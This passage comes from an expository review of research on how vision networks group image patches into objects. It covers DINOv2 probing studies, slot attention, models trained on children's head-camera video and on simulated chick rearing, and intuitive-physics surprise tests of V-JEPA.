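A linear probe could not do this, because it scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. Suppose one number in the embeddings is +1 for patches on the upper sheet and −1 for patches on the lower one. The product of two patches' numbers is 1 if they are on the same sheet and −1 otherwise. Their sum is 2 or −2 if they are on the same sheet and 0 otherwise, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. Self-attention also multiplies pairs of embeddings, so a network could use information in this form.

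Most pairs of patches come from different objects, and a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues report these results for the best layer of each network:

| Network | Training target | Accuracy | Gain over 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | matching crops | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
| DINOv2-Base | matching crops | 87.5% | 14.9 points |
| DINOv2-Large | matching crops | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
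| DINOv2-Giant | matching crops | 88.8% | 16.2 points |
| Supervised network | human labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | captions | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Masked autoencoder | hidden pixels | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

DINOv2-Large makes about 64% fewer errors than the constant answer (17.6/27.4). The masked autoencoder makes about 14% fewer, and is slightly less accurate than a simple rule (77.16%) that answers "same" when two patches' embeddings are closer than a threshold distance.

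A probe could score well by recognising categories, since two patches that belong to different kinds of thing must belong to different objects. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another probe to assign each patch to a category and compared the categories of each pair. It did worse than the quadratic probe. They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of a different make, and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers the probe mostly distinguished the cars, but in the later layers it increasingly grouped them all as one object.

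Position probably explains this change. If two patches have identical pixels, the network can treat them differently only by using the signal for their positions. Li and colleagues found that a patch's position became harder to read near the end of the network, at about the point where the identical cars merged. DINOv2 may therefore separate two identical sheets halfway through and lose the distinction before its final layer, although the evidence for merging comes from a few constructed pictures.

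### Whether the network uses the signal

To test whether this information affects what DINOv2 does, Li and colleagues used the probe's table W to extract the part of each embedding that the probe relies on, and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. A patch of the sheet might then carry the grouping information of a patch of the desk.

After a complete shuffle at layer 18, the overlap score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the score for marking regions by category fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. DINOv2's error in matching crops rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When Li and colleagues instead gave every patch the average for its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

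The increase in the matching error is the most relevant result because it measures performance on the network's own task rather than that of a classifier the researchers added later. It shows that DINOv2 uses something in the shuffled part. But that part may also contain information about colour, texture or category, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with shuffling an unrelated part of the same size. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

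### Why the training target might matter

Li and colleagues suggest that DINO's training encourages grouping because different crops of a photograph often show the same object. Matching those crops favours features that one part of the object shares with the rest. Labels and captions may have a weaker effect of this kind, because they attach one word to all the patches of an object. A network that fills in hidden pixels can often do so from nearby colours and textures without identifying where the object ends.

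This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the training target, because DINOv2 learned from about 110 times as many images as the masked autoencoder. Other evidence suggests that masked autoencoders learn more about objects than the probe detected. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that their attention maps can overlap with outlined objects about as well as DINO's. The network in *Siamese Masked Autoencoders* (2023), which filled in hidden patches of video frames, gave high attention to object boundaries, which the paper attributes to motion. When a sheet slides across a desk, it moves as one piece, so a network that predicts the next frame can learn where the sheet ends.

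### A signal that fades with distance

An accuracy of 90.2% could hide a systematic weakness, because it averages over near and distant pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, trained similar probes and then looked only at pairs from the same object. The probability that the probe gave the right answer fell as the patches lay further apart, and then levelled off. Singal describes the fall with the curve

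P(same object | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the floor that remains at long distances. For DINOv3 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the fit gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. The measured probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs. If we take that as the value at distance zero, a is about 0.26, and we can work out what the curve implies for two corners of a sheet:

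- 5.5 patches apart: 0.26 × e⁻¹ + 0.43 ≈ 0.53
- 15 patches apart: 0.26 × e^(−15/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.45

These two values were calculated from the fitted curve, not measured, but Singal measured 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where each image was 37 patches wide, 15 patches would be about two-fifths of the width. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so 0.5 is neutral, and the probe's output for corners that far apart slightly favours the wrong answer.

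Object size also has a large effect. On pairs from the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Large objects do worse mainly because they contain more distant pairs. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, objects of different sizes gave similar results. The fall in accuracy appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP, but the amount varied a good deal with the probe, so the figure of 5.5 patches is not a fixed property of the network.

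The probe also had more trouble separating two objects of the same category, such as two sheets, than two of different categories, such as a sheet and a pen. The gap was 12 to 13 points and remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A classifier that used only embedding similarity showed a gap of about 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance accounts for less than half of the probe's gap.

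Singal concludes that the floor reflects category, which would explain why distant patches of one object remain weakly linked. The evidence is thin and rests partly on the floor and the same-category difference rising and falling together across only four layers in each network. On COCO, the difference was also largest for small objects and faded for large ones, whereas the effect of category should remain at long distances if it explained the floor.

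When Singal matched objects for size, covering part of an object made no clear difference, which suggests that a network might still group the parts of the sheet with a pen across it. But Huang and colleagues found that the share of binding information they could recover from DINOv2 fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as objects in a computer-drawn scene hid more of one another. They tested a single embedding averaged over the image, which may lose information that individual patches retain. They also increased the overlap by lowering the camera, which changes other things about the picture.

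### An object, or local coherence plus a category

Singal's results raise the possibility that the network never represents the sheet as one object. Nearby patches may have related embeddings, and patches of the same category may have similar embeddings wherever they are. These two tendencies together could give the right answer for most pairs of patches in most photographs. They would fail for the two overlapping sheets, which are close together, look the same and belong to the same category.

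Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, removed differences in appearance by drawing two identical blobs in each image. Their probe was more accurate when the blobs were whole than when rotating or rearranging patches had broken up the outlines. It still did far better than chance on the broken blobs, so an unbroken outline is only one of the cues. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that gave a neighbouring patch more weight when the outline continued into it. Disabling these heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for broken ones. A network with such heads could follow the edge of the upper sheet across the lower one.

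*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. It compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category in the same photograph. Each comparison matched the distance and direction between patches, so neither category nor distance could give the answer. A method's score was how often it ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Similarity between DINOv2's embeddings scored only 0.563, but the attention weights in its best head scored 0.795. That head was chosen using labels from 102 photographs and tested on others.

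In that head, the patches of one object tend to give most weight to the same region of the image. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of this region the patches' address. Parts of one person, such as the head and torso, usually shared an address, and comparing addresses separated people with a score of 0.935. Two pixel-for-pixel copies of a zebra had different addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other's moved by about one.

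This is good evidence that the network does more than combine local coherence with a category. Masked autoencoders scored 0.812 on this test, at least as high as DINOv2, so they apparently do learn to group patches but represent the result in a way that the earlier probe could not detect.

An address is a place in the image, so two overlapping sheets might have addresses too close together to separate. The information may also have only a limited effect on later layers. Sabri and colleagues edited the query of a patch on one person so that its attention in this head moved to another person. Attention in later layers shifted slightly but remained stronger on the original person. The head therefore helps to group patches, but the experiment does not show that it gives each object a lasting identity that the rest of the network can use.

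### Networks with slots built in

Other researchers build the grouping into the network. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a small number of slots, each meant to hold the description of one object. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a list of embeddings, one for each location.
2. Each slot starts with random numbers drawn from the same distribution, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object.
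3. Each slot produces a query and each location a key. Their product scores how well the location fits the slot.
4. At each location, the slots compete for shares that add up to 1. If a patch of paper scores 2 for one slot and 0 for another, their shares are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12.
5. Each slot takes an average of the values from all locations, weighted by its shares, and uses it to update its numbers.
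6. Steps 3 to 5 run three times. A slot that has taken some white patches comes to fit other patches of the same sheet better.
7. A second network draws a picture and a mask from each slot separately, and the masks determine how the pictures combine. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original.

The training target does not specify objects. The slots tend to specialise because each can hold only limited information and must reconstruct its part of the scene without the others. The theorem on recovering objects gives conditions under which the slots are guaranteed to separate the objects, but real photographs often don't meet them.

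On computer-drawn scenes of up to six simple solid shapes, slot attention scored 98.8 on a measure of how well its groups matched the real objects, where 100 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0. A similar network without competition between slots scored 60.4. The measure ignores the background, so a slot could include some background along with its object without lowering the score.

Natural photographs are much harder. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing slot models are too sensitive to low-level features and capture only limited information about contours and shapes. A model might therefore split the sheet between two slots if a shadow falls across it. Designers also usually have to choose the number of slots in advance, a restriction that *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove.

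According to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the most common remedy is to have the slots reproduce DINO's embeddings instead of pixels, as the model DINOSAUR does. A shadowed patch of the sheet and a lit one should differ less in DINO's embeddings than in their pixels. But the slots then organise information that DINO, a network without slots, has already extracted.

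Sabri and colleagues compared the groups from one such model, SPOT, with groups they formed directly from the queries in their chosen attention heads. On 1,587 COCO photographs with at least two objects of the same category, SPOT scored 0.356 on the same grouping measure, where 1 is perfect, and the groups from DINOv2's queries scored 0.615. This gap overstates the disadvantage of slots, because SPOT was built on the older DINO, and the groups from DINO's queries scored 0.398. The researchers also used labels to choose the heads and adjust the grouping, which gave their method some help SPOT did not have.

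### Whether slots are still needed

In 2025, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argued in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that researchers should stop treating the separation of objects into slots as the main problem, because general segmentation models, which outline everything in a picture without naming it, already do this better. The comparison used artificial scenes containing 11 to 23 realistic scanned objects. The segmentation models had not trained on these scenes, while the best slot model had.

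| Model | Kind | Grouping score | Overlap with true outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | slots | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | slots, trained further on such scenes | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | segmentation | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | segmentation | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object and passed it to an ordinary image network. On a test where misleading backgrounds tend to cause errors, accuracy was 78.5% with outlines from the segmentation model HQES and 71.5% with outlines from FT-DINOSAUR. Choosing which of the cut-out objects to classify remained difficult.

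This is a strong case for using a segmentation model to find the sheets on a desk. It does not show that a network can discover objects from raw images, because HQES and SAM learned from outlines that came, directly or indirectly, from human annotators who had already decided what counts as one object. Slot models have to divide images into objects without such outlines, so their lower scores better indicate how difficult the task is.

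Li and colleagues also challenge slots, suggesting that if ordinary vision transformers already learn to group patches, strengthening that ability through better training may be enough. Slots would still have a practical advantage, since each one is a separate description that another program can use directly, whereas the grouping in DINOv2 is spread across patches and attention heads. For this reason, researchers still use slots in models that predict how a scene will change.

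## Networks trained on what an infant or a newborn animal sees

Most networks that group the patches of an object, including DINOv2, learned from photographs that adults had taken and chosen to post, so the photographers' choices may have helped the networks learn this grouping. An infant sees things half covered, badly lit and in motion, mostly in the same few rooms.

To test whether such experience is enough, researchers record or simulate what a child or an animal saw, train a network on that alone, and check which abilities appear. If the network gains an ability, then ordinary experience contains enough information for it and the training method can extract that information, though children may learn in some other way. Failure is harder to interpret, because it could result from the method, the camera or the amount of footage.

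### Video from three children's heads

Much of this work uses SAYCam, a collection of video from three children known as S, A and Y. The children wore head-mounted cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate convolutional network for each child, with 221 hours of video from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. They cut the video into 288-second episodes, about 2,760 of them for S, and trained each network to predict which episode a single frame came from.

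The method relies on the things in a scene usually changing more slowly than the pixels. While a child plays at a desk for five minutes, a sheet of paper may slide, tilt and fall into shadow, and the network has to identify the same episode throughout. But the wallpaper is as useful as the sheet for this, so the task does not favour objects over their surroundings.

Orhan and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear probes on about 58,000 labelled frames from S's video, in 26 categories such as cat, car and chair. They left out "book" because it had far more frames than most of the other categories. A second test used videos of 360 toys and other small objects in 12 categories. The probe was trained on 27 objects in each category and tested on the other three.

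The networks did well on both tests, sometimes better than a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on A's or Y's video could also classify frames from S's. An untrained network and a simple description of edges generally did poorly, so similarity between pixels does not explain the results. But when the researchers mapped which parts of a picture supported the answer "cat", the area usually extended well beyond the cat, so the networks may have relied partly on the surroundings.

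Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, repeated the experiment with vision transformers and three self-supervised methods. They used nine tests, including classifying images into ImageNet's categories, recognising places and marking regions of a picture by category. Of the three methods, DINO scored highest and masked autoencoders lowest. The table gives the DINO networks' average scores as a percentage of the score of the same network trained on all of ImageNet.

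| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

An untrained network already scores 18.6, so S's video produced about 63% of the improvement that ImageNet did (51.1/81.4). But it took many more images. At the five frames per second that Orhan and Lake used, 194 hours is about 3.5 million frames, and training on them worked no better than training on 128,000 photographs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and one child's surroundings contain far fewer kinds of thing than ImageNet does. The adults' footage gave similar results, so these averages show no special benefit from a child's point of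 view.

Some broad categories emerged from training without labels. When Orhan and Lake averaged the embeddings of each ImageNet category, the averages for different kinds of dog tended to be close together, and the same was true of birds, vehicles, musical instruments and clothing. This structure was absent or much weaker in an untrained network.

The networks were worse than the one trained on all of ImageNet at separating objects from backgrounds. Their attention maps covered more of the background. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, which led Orhan and Lake to suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds to learn this. If a sheet of paper always lies on the same desk, training does little to make the network represent the two separately. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete pictures from the top half. These networks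 continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline but could not draw plausible legs for a dog.

Orhan and Lake conclude that children may not need an innate ability to segment objects or an innate tendency to generalise by kind. They leave open whether more footage would bring such networks to human level. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 11,000 hours of experience by the age of two and a half, more than 50 times what S's camera recorded.

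### What spoken words add

The category names in these experiments came from the researchers' labels. A network trained only on the video might group sheets of paper together, but it could not connect the group with the word "paper".

In 2024 Vong and colleagues published a model that also learned from the words spoken to a child. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), they trained it on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, using the same method as CLIP, and it learned to associate words with objects. Such a model embeds words and images in the same space, so a researcher can test it without training a probe, by checking which picture lies closest to the word "ball". *EgoBabyVLM* adds that questions remain about how robust and general this learning is.

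Networks trained on images alone therefore formed some groups that match human categories, but linking a group to its name required speech. Speech can also change the groups, as captions do for CLIP.

Later models of this kind do not always train on everything the child received. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained on 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours, after using X-CLIP, a video version of CLIP, to discard clips whose speech did not match the picture closely enough. A real child also hears speech that doesn't match what is in view, such as someone saying "paper" while looking for it in another room. Removing such cases makes the problem easier, and it relies on a model already trained to match words with images. Success after this filtering is therefore weaker evidence that the child's own experience was enough.

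### Which pixels move together

A larger collection, BabyView, now has 868 hours of video from 34 children aged from about five months to five years. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used it to train a network that finds objects by predicting motion. No labels or outlines are involved:

1. The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from a second frame, which the camera recorded 150 to 450 milliseconds later.
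2. Training reduces the error in the predicted pixels of the second frame, as in a masked autoencoder. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the few patches show how they have moved.
3. To find the sheet of paper after training, the researchers take one patch of the sheet and place it slightly to the left in the second frame.
4. They compare the network's prediction with what it predicts when the patch has not moved.
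5. The pixels that move along with the patch count as the object.

If the network has learned that a sheet moves as one piece, it will predict that shifting one corner moves the whole sheet and leaves the desk in place. This is close to the mathematical definition of an object as something whose parts cannot change independently.

On a test of finding separate, bounded objects, the network did about as well as versions of Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on outlines drawn by people, but slightly worse than SAM2, another segmentation model. Given images from two viewpoints, it judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy. It also nearly always predicted correctly what would move over a fraction of a second when a hand pushed or lifted something. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks.

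Aw and colleagues also showed the network the single child's video only once, in roughly chronological order, and the network did about as well. This improves on *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories* (2021), in which a network that learned from S's video as a continuous stream did worse than one trained on randomly chosen frames.

The remaining gap between networks trained on children's video and those trained on web images therefore depends on the task. It is fairly small for grouping pixels and predicting motion, since Aw and colleagues' network kept most of the performance that the same design reached with about 7,000 hours of more varied video. It is still large for sorting things into kinds. Aw and colleagues note that earlier self-supervised methods do much worse on children's video than on ImageNet, and their own network does not address named categories.

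The result also depends on how researchers look for objects in the network. When Aw and colleagues compared embeddings instead of moving a patch, their network did worse than DINOv3. The researchers supplied the instruction to move one patch and see what follows, which already contains much of the idea of an object.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Head cameras record only a small part of a child's life, but researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Justin Wood in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees.

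Chicks become attached to the first object they see and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised it from all 12, even when a new view of it differed more in its pixels from the familiar view than the other object did.

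Chicks need very little visual experience to learn to recognise objects, but it has to be of the right kind. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could recognise an object from new angles after seeing only three images of it, each turned 15 degrees from the last. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Recognition also fails if the first object a chick sees moves too fast.

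Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine to give networks the same surroundings. A simulated animal moved around in it while a camera on its head recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition. The researchers trained convolutional networks on these images with five self-supervised methods. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two objects using 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

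Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, did the same with transformers, whose design assumes less about how images are laid out. Their method uses time as the teacher. It makes the embedding of each frame similar to those of the next two frames, which together cover 300 milliseconds, and different from the rest. The quantity that training reduces is

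loss = −log [(e^(s₁/0.5) + e^(s₂/0.5)) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/0.5)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the frame's similarities to the next two frames, and the sum covers every other frame in the batch, including those two. If there are six other frames, all with a similarity of 0.8, the fraction is 2/6 and the loss is 1.10. If the four unrelated frames drop to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.47. As the object turns, the loss links each view to the next, so views from quite different angles can end up close together. Transformers of all four sizes matched or beat the chicks when the probe learned from 11 of the viewpoint ranges, although the smallest did less well than the others.

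The networks had an important advantage over the chicks because the probe learned from labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, while a chick saw one object from one range and received no labels. When Pandey, Lee and colleagues trained the probe on a single range, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

Untrained networks with random weights also did surprisingly well. A 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer one scored 76.1%. Training with the best method raised the small network to 88.9% but improved the large one by only 4.2 points. Much of the large network's success therefore came from its structure and the labelled probe, so the small network is better evidence of learning.

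Both groups conclude that general learning methods can develop this kind of recognition from the views available to a newborn animal, without built-in knowledge of objects. This seems right for recognising one particular object from new angles, such as a sheet of paper that someone has tilted. But a chick that has seen only one object has had no chance to learn what different objects of the same kind have in common.

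### Comparing amounts of experience

Pandey, Wood and Wood argue that transformers need no more data than newborn animals do. They trained on 80,000 images from each chamber, taken at 10 per second, or a little over two hours of simulated experience, compared with a chick's week. But the network went through the images 100 times, so it processed 8 million images.

The number of times a network sees the same footage during training varies widely. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares two versions of V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. The version trained on BabyView processed about 1,500 hours' worth of clips, less than twice the length of the collection. The version trained on SAYCam's 472 hours processed 405.5 million training samples, or nearly 240 for every second of footage. The second version therefore learned from very little data when measured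 in hours of video, but from a great deal when measured in training samples. Aw and colleagues' network avoids most of this ambiguity because it went through one child's video only once.

### What acting adds

A child and a chick choose where to look and what to approach, whereas all these networks learned from recordings. Orhan and Lake point out that a child's video already reflects the child's choices, so a network trained on it benefits somewhat from them. But the network cannot choose what to look at next, and it cannot learn the shape of a cup by touch.

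*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) puts networks in a situation closer to the chick's. An artificial agent moves around the virtual chamber and must show through its behaviour that it recognises the object. It is motivated by rewards it generates itself, so the test needs no labelled probe.

*Bootstrap Learning of Foundational Representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulated robot that must learn even what its own sensors and motors do, starting from streams of unlabelled numbers. The robot moves at random and records which sensors give similar readings. Those sensors are probably close together, so the program can work out how the sensors are arranged. It then learns what each motor signal does by observing how the whole pattern of readings shifts.

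In a later experiment, a real robot learned to pick out objects. It started with a map dividing the space around it into occupied and empty cells. If a cell changed from clearly occupied to clearly empty, or the reverse, the robot treated the readings there as coming from something that moves. It grouped these readings into clusters, tracked each cluster over time, modeled the cluster's shape if it was stable, and sorted similar shapes into categories. The robot would treat a sheet of paper that nobody ever moved as part of the desk under it.

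The robot measured distances with a laser instead of using a camera, and Kuipers and colleagues left learning from vision for later. They also supplied the method for building the map, expecting but not showing that a robot could learn it. The programme covered several stages between raw signals and objects but did not connect them all.

Acting matters most for concepts that depend on what a thing allows or prevents. Hay, Stark and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Behavior Is Everything*, using containers in a simple two-dimensional world. Some of the things that looked like containers had holes. The agent saw only the three-by-three square of pixels around itself. To decide whether it was inside a container, it moved down until something stopped it, checked for a wall on each side, and then signalled yes or no.

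| Learner | Average accuracy at classifying |
|---|---|
| Passive network that sees the whole scene | 79.9% |
| Acting agent trained directly on each concept | 74.5% |
| Acting agent with a general set of simpler skills | 80.2% |
| Acting agent with simpler skills chosen for the concept | 84.9% |

The averages combine results that varied by concept. The acting agents did best on containers and on whether an object would move when pushed, which a still image may not reveal, just as a person may not be able to tell by looking whether a sheet of paper is glued to a desk. For concepts that depended more on visible differences, the passive network did about as well or better.

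The agent trained directly on each concept did worse overall than the passive network, so acting was not enough by itself. The best agent needed a sequence of easier lessons that people had designed, and it received a reward whenever its answer matched a hidden label. The experiment is good evidence that the concept of a container includes what one can do with it, but it does not show that an agent would discover that concept through its own exploration.

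### The head start from evolution

Evolution shaped the brains of chicks and infants before they saw anything, while these networks started with random weights. A nativist can therefore object that a network's success does not show that the chick learned in the same way. And when a network fails where an infant succeeds, the reason may only be that the infant inherited something useful.

The usual reply is that a network's architecture and training target stand in for evolution. The chick experiments support this, because the structure of the untrained networks was enough to make the objects easier to tell apart. Training targets build in further assumptions. Linking frames 300 milliseconds apart assumes that a scene rarely changes completely in that time, and the colour distortions in DINO assume that colour is often unimportant. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that such distortions are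 not a realistic part of a child's experience.

Aw and colleagues accept a limited form of nativism. They suggest that a child may inherit an architecture, a way of learning, and procedures for extracting things such as depth and objects, and learn everything else from experience. These procedures would be short enough for genes to encode. The researchers think their results count against stronger theories, in which infants also inherit a lot of knowledge about objects.

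That is persuasive about the amount of inherited knowledge. But the procedure for finding objects is much more specific than an assumption about time or colour, and it performs some of the functions of the innate object system that Carey proposes. A network that found the procedure on its own would be better evidence against her view. Some of what looks innate may also come from experience before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this possibility with networks.

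Kuipers and colleagues set aside the question of what is learned and what is innate, observing that one species may have to learn what another inherits. For networks, the similar question is how much the designers supplied. In the chick experiments, the designers supplied general assumptions about space and time, plus a labelled probe. Aw and colleagues needed no labels, but they had to specify how the network should look for an object.

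## Tests of whether video models expect objects to persist

A network that can detect a visible sheet of paper may still have no expectation about where the sheet is once a book covers it. Photographs cannot test this because the hidden sheet does not appear in them. Researchers instead use video and a method that psychologists developed for infants, who cannot say what they expect.

### What infants expect

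In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant usually watches one event repeatedly until its attention drops. The experimenter then shows two new events that are as alike as practical, except that one is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that it violated their expectations.

In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke used a related method to study partly hidden objects. Four-month-olds watched a rod move from side to side behind a block that covered its middle. Kellman and Spelke then took the block away and showed the infants either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the visible ends for parts of a single rod. They had no such preference if the rod had stayed still behind the block. At that age, infants seem to group parts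 that move together but not parts that only look alike and line up.

Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested infants' expectations about a fully hidden object in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or swung on through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times.

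Spelke explained results like these by a few principles that she thinks infants apply to all objects:

- Cohesion: the parts of an object stay connected as it moves.
- Boundedness: separate objects do not merge, even when they touch.
- Continuity: an object follows an unbroken path and does not vanish or jump.
- Contact: one object changes another's motion only by touching it.

Critics doubt that looking times show that infants expect objects to persist. In 1999, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer left out the repeated showings and found that infants looked longer at the screen's full swing whether or not a box stood in the way. They concluded that infants prefer more movement. Baillargeon and her colleagues had earlier run a control with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing, and the results supported their interpretation. Another objection is that infants do not usually search for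 a hidden toy until about eight months. Defenders reply that searching also requires planning and carrying out a sequence of actions.

Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* cites an experiment in which infants reacted to an unexpected event by looking at a particular region, but their total looking time did not reveal the reaction. The rotating-screen experiment alone is therefore weak evidence for a concept.

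### Turning the method into a score

With networks, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time, and they call this error surprise. The network receives the first part of a clip and predicts the rest. Suppose it predicts the embedding (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for the moment when someone lifts the book. If the sheet is there and the actual embedding is (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), the differences add up to 0.2. If the sheet has vanished and the actual embedding is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), they add up to 1.5. The network succeeds on a pair of clips if its error is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%.

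Some events are harder to predict than others, whether or not they are possible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by using four clips of each scene. In one example, a ball rolls down a path and either changes direction or continues straight. Continuing is impossible if a brick is in the way, and changing direction is impossible if there is no brick. A network that always has a higher error when the ball changes direction gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%.

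In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues applied the method to PLATO, a network they trained on computer-drawn videos. PLATO received an outline of every object along with the pixels. One part turned each object into a separate embedding, and another predicted how those embeddings would change. PLATO learned several physical principles, including continuity and solidity, and this depended on having a separate embedding for each object. The result is therefore evidence that a network can learn how objects behave when it is given their outlines. The student magazine Yale Scientific noted that getting the same results from plain video was still a future step.

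### V-JEPA

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, which is trained without object outlines or labels. During training, it receives videos with large blocks removed, usually for the whole length of the clip. One network embeds what remains, and a second, the predictor, predicts the embeddings of the missing parts. The target embeddings come from a copy of the first network whose weights are a running average of that network's weights, as in DINO.

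To test V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues gave it C frames and had it predict the next M:

surprise at time t = ‖predicted embeddings − actual embeddings‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, as in the book example. This sum was averaged over many starting points in each clip. The largest V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-drawn, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed events.

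The researchers used a smaller version, trained on tutorial videos, to break down the results by principle. The table gives the average percentage correct for five trained networks, with the average for 20 untrained ones in brackets. A dash means the researchers reported no separate result.

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects do not appear or vanish | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
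| Objects follow a continuous path | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Objects keep their shape | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Objects need support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Unsupported objects fall | – | 74.9 (55.3) | no clear gain |
| Motion does not change by itself | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Objects do not pass through each other | – | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Objects keep their colour | – | no clear gain | – |
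| Objects move when hit | – | no clear gain | – |

V-JEPA did best on tests involving a single object and worst on tests of how objects interact. Some of the failures occurred simply because V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity depend on details shown earlier in the video, such as whether a cup has a bottom.

The difference in surprise within a pair is also very small. For vanishing objects in IntPhys, the error was about 0.56, and the impossible clip raised it by about 0.008 on average. The standard deviation of errors across different possible clips was 0.016, twice that amount. The method works because the two clips in a pair are nearly identical. When Garrido and colleagues had V-JEPA judge clips one at a time, using the highest surprise in each clip, its error rates rose to between 19% and 30%. Online workers had slightly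 higher error rates, between 24% and 38%. When the break in an object's path happened out of sight, V-JEPA's error rate was 43.9%, not far from guessing.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that networks don't need innate knowledge of objects to learn these principles. When they trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of distinct video, it still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. However, they kept total training equal to 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. They also chose the value of C that gave the best score for each principle, although fixing C at two frames lowered the scores only slightly. The results count against the claim that a learner must start with Spelke's principles, at least for permanence and continuity, but they don't show how infants learn them.

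### Pixels or embeddings

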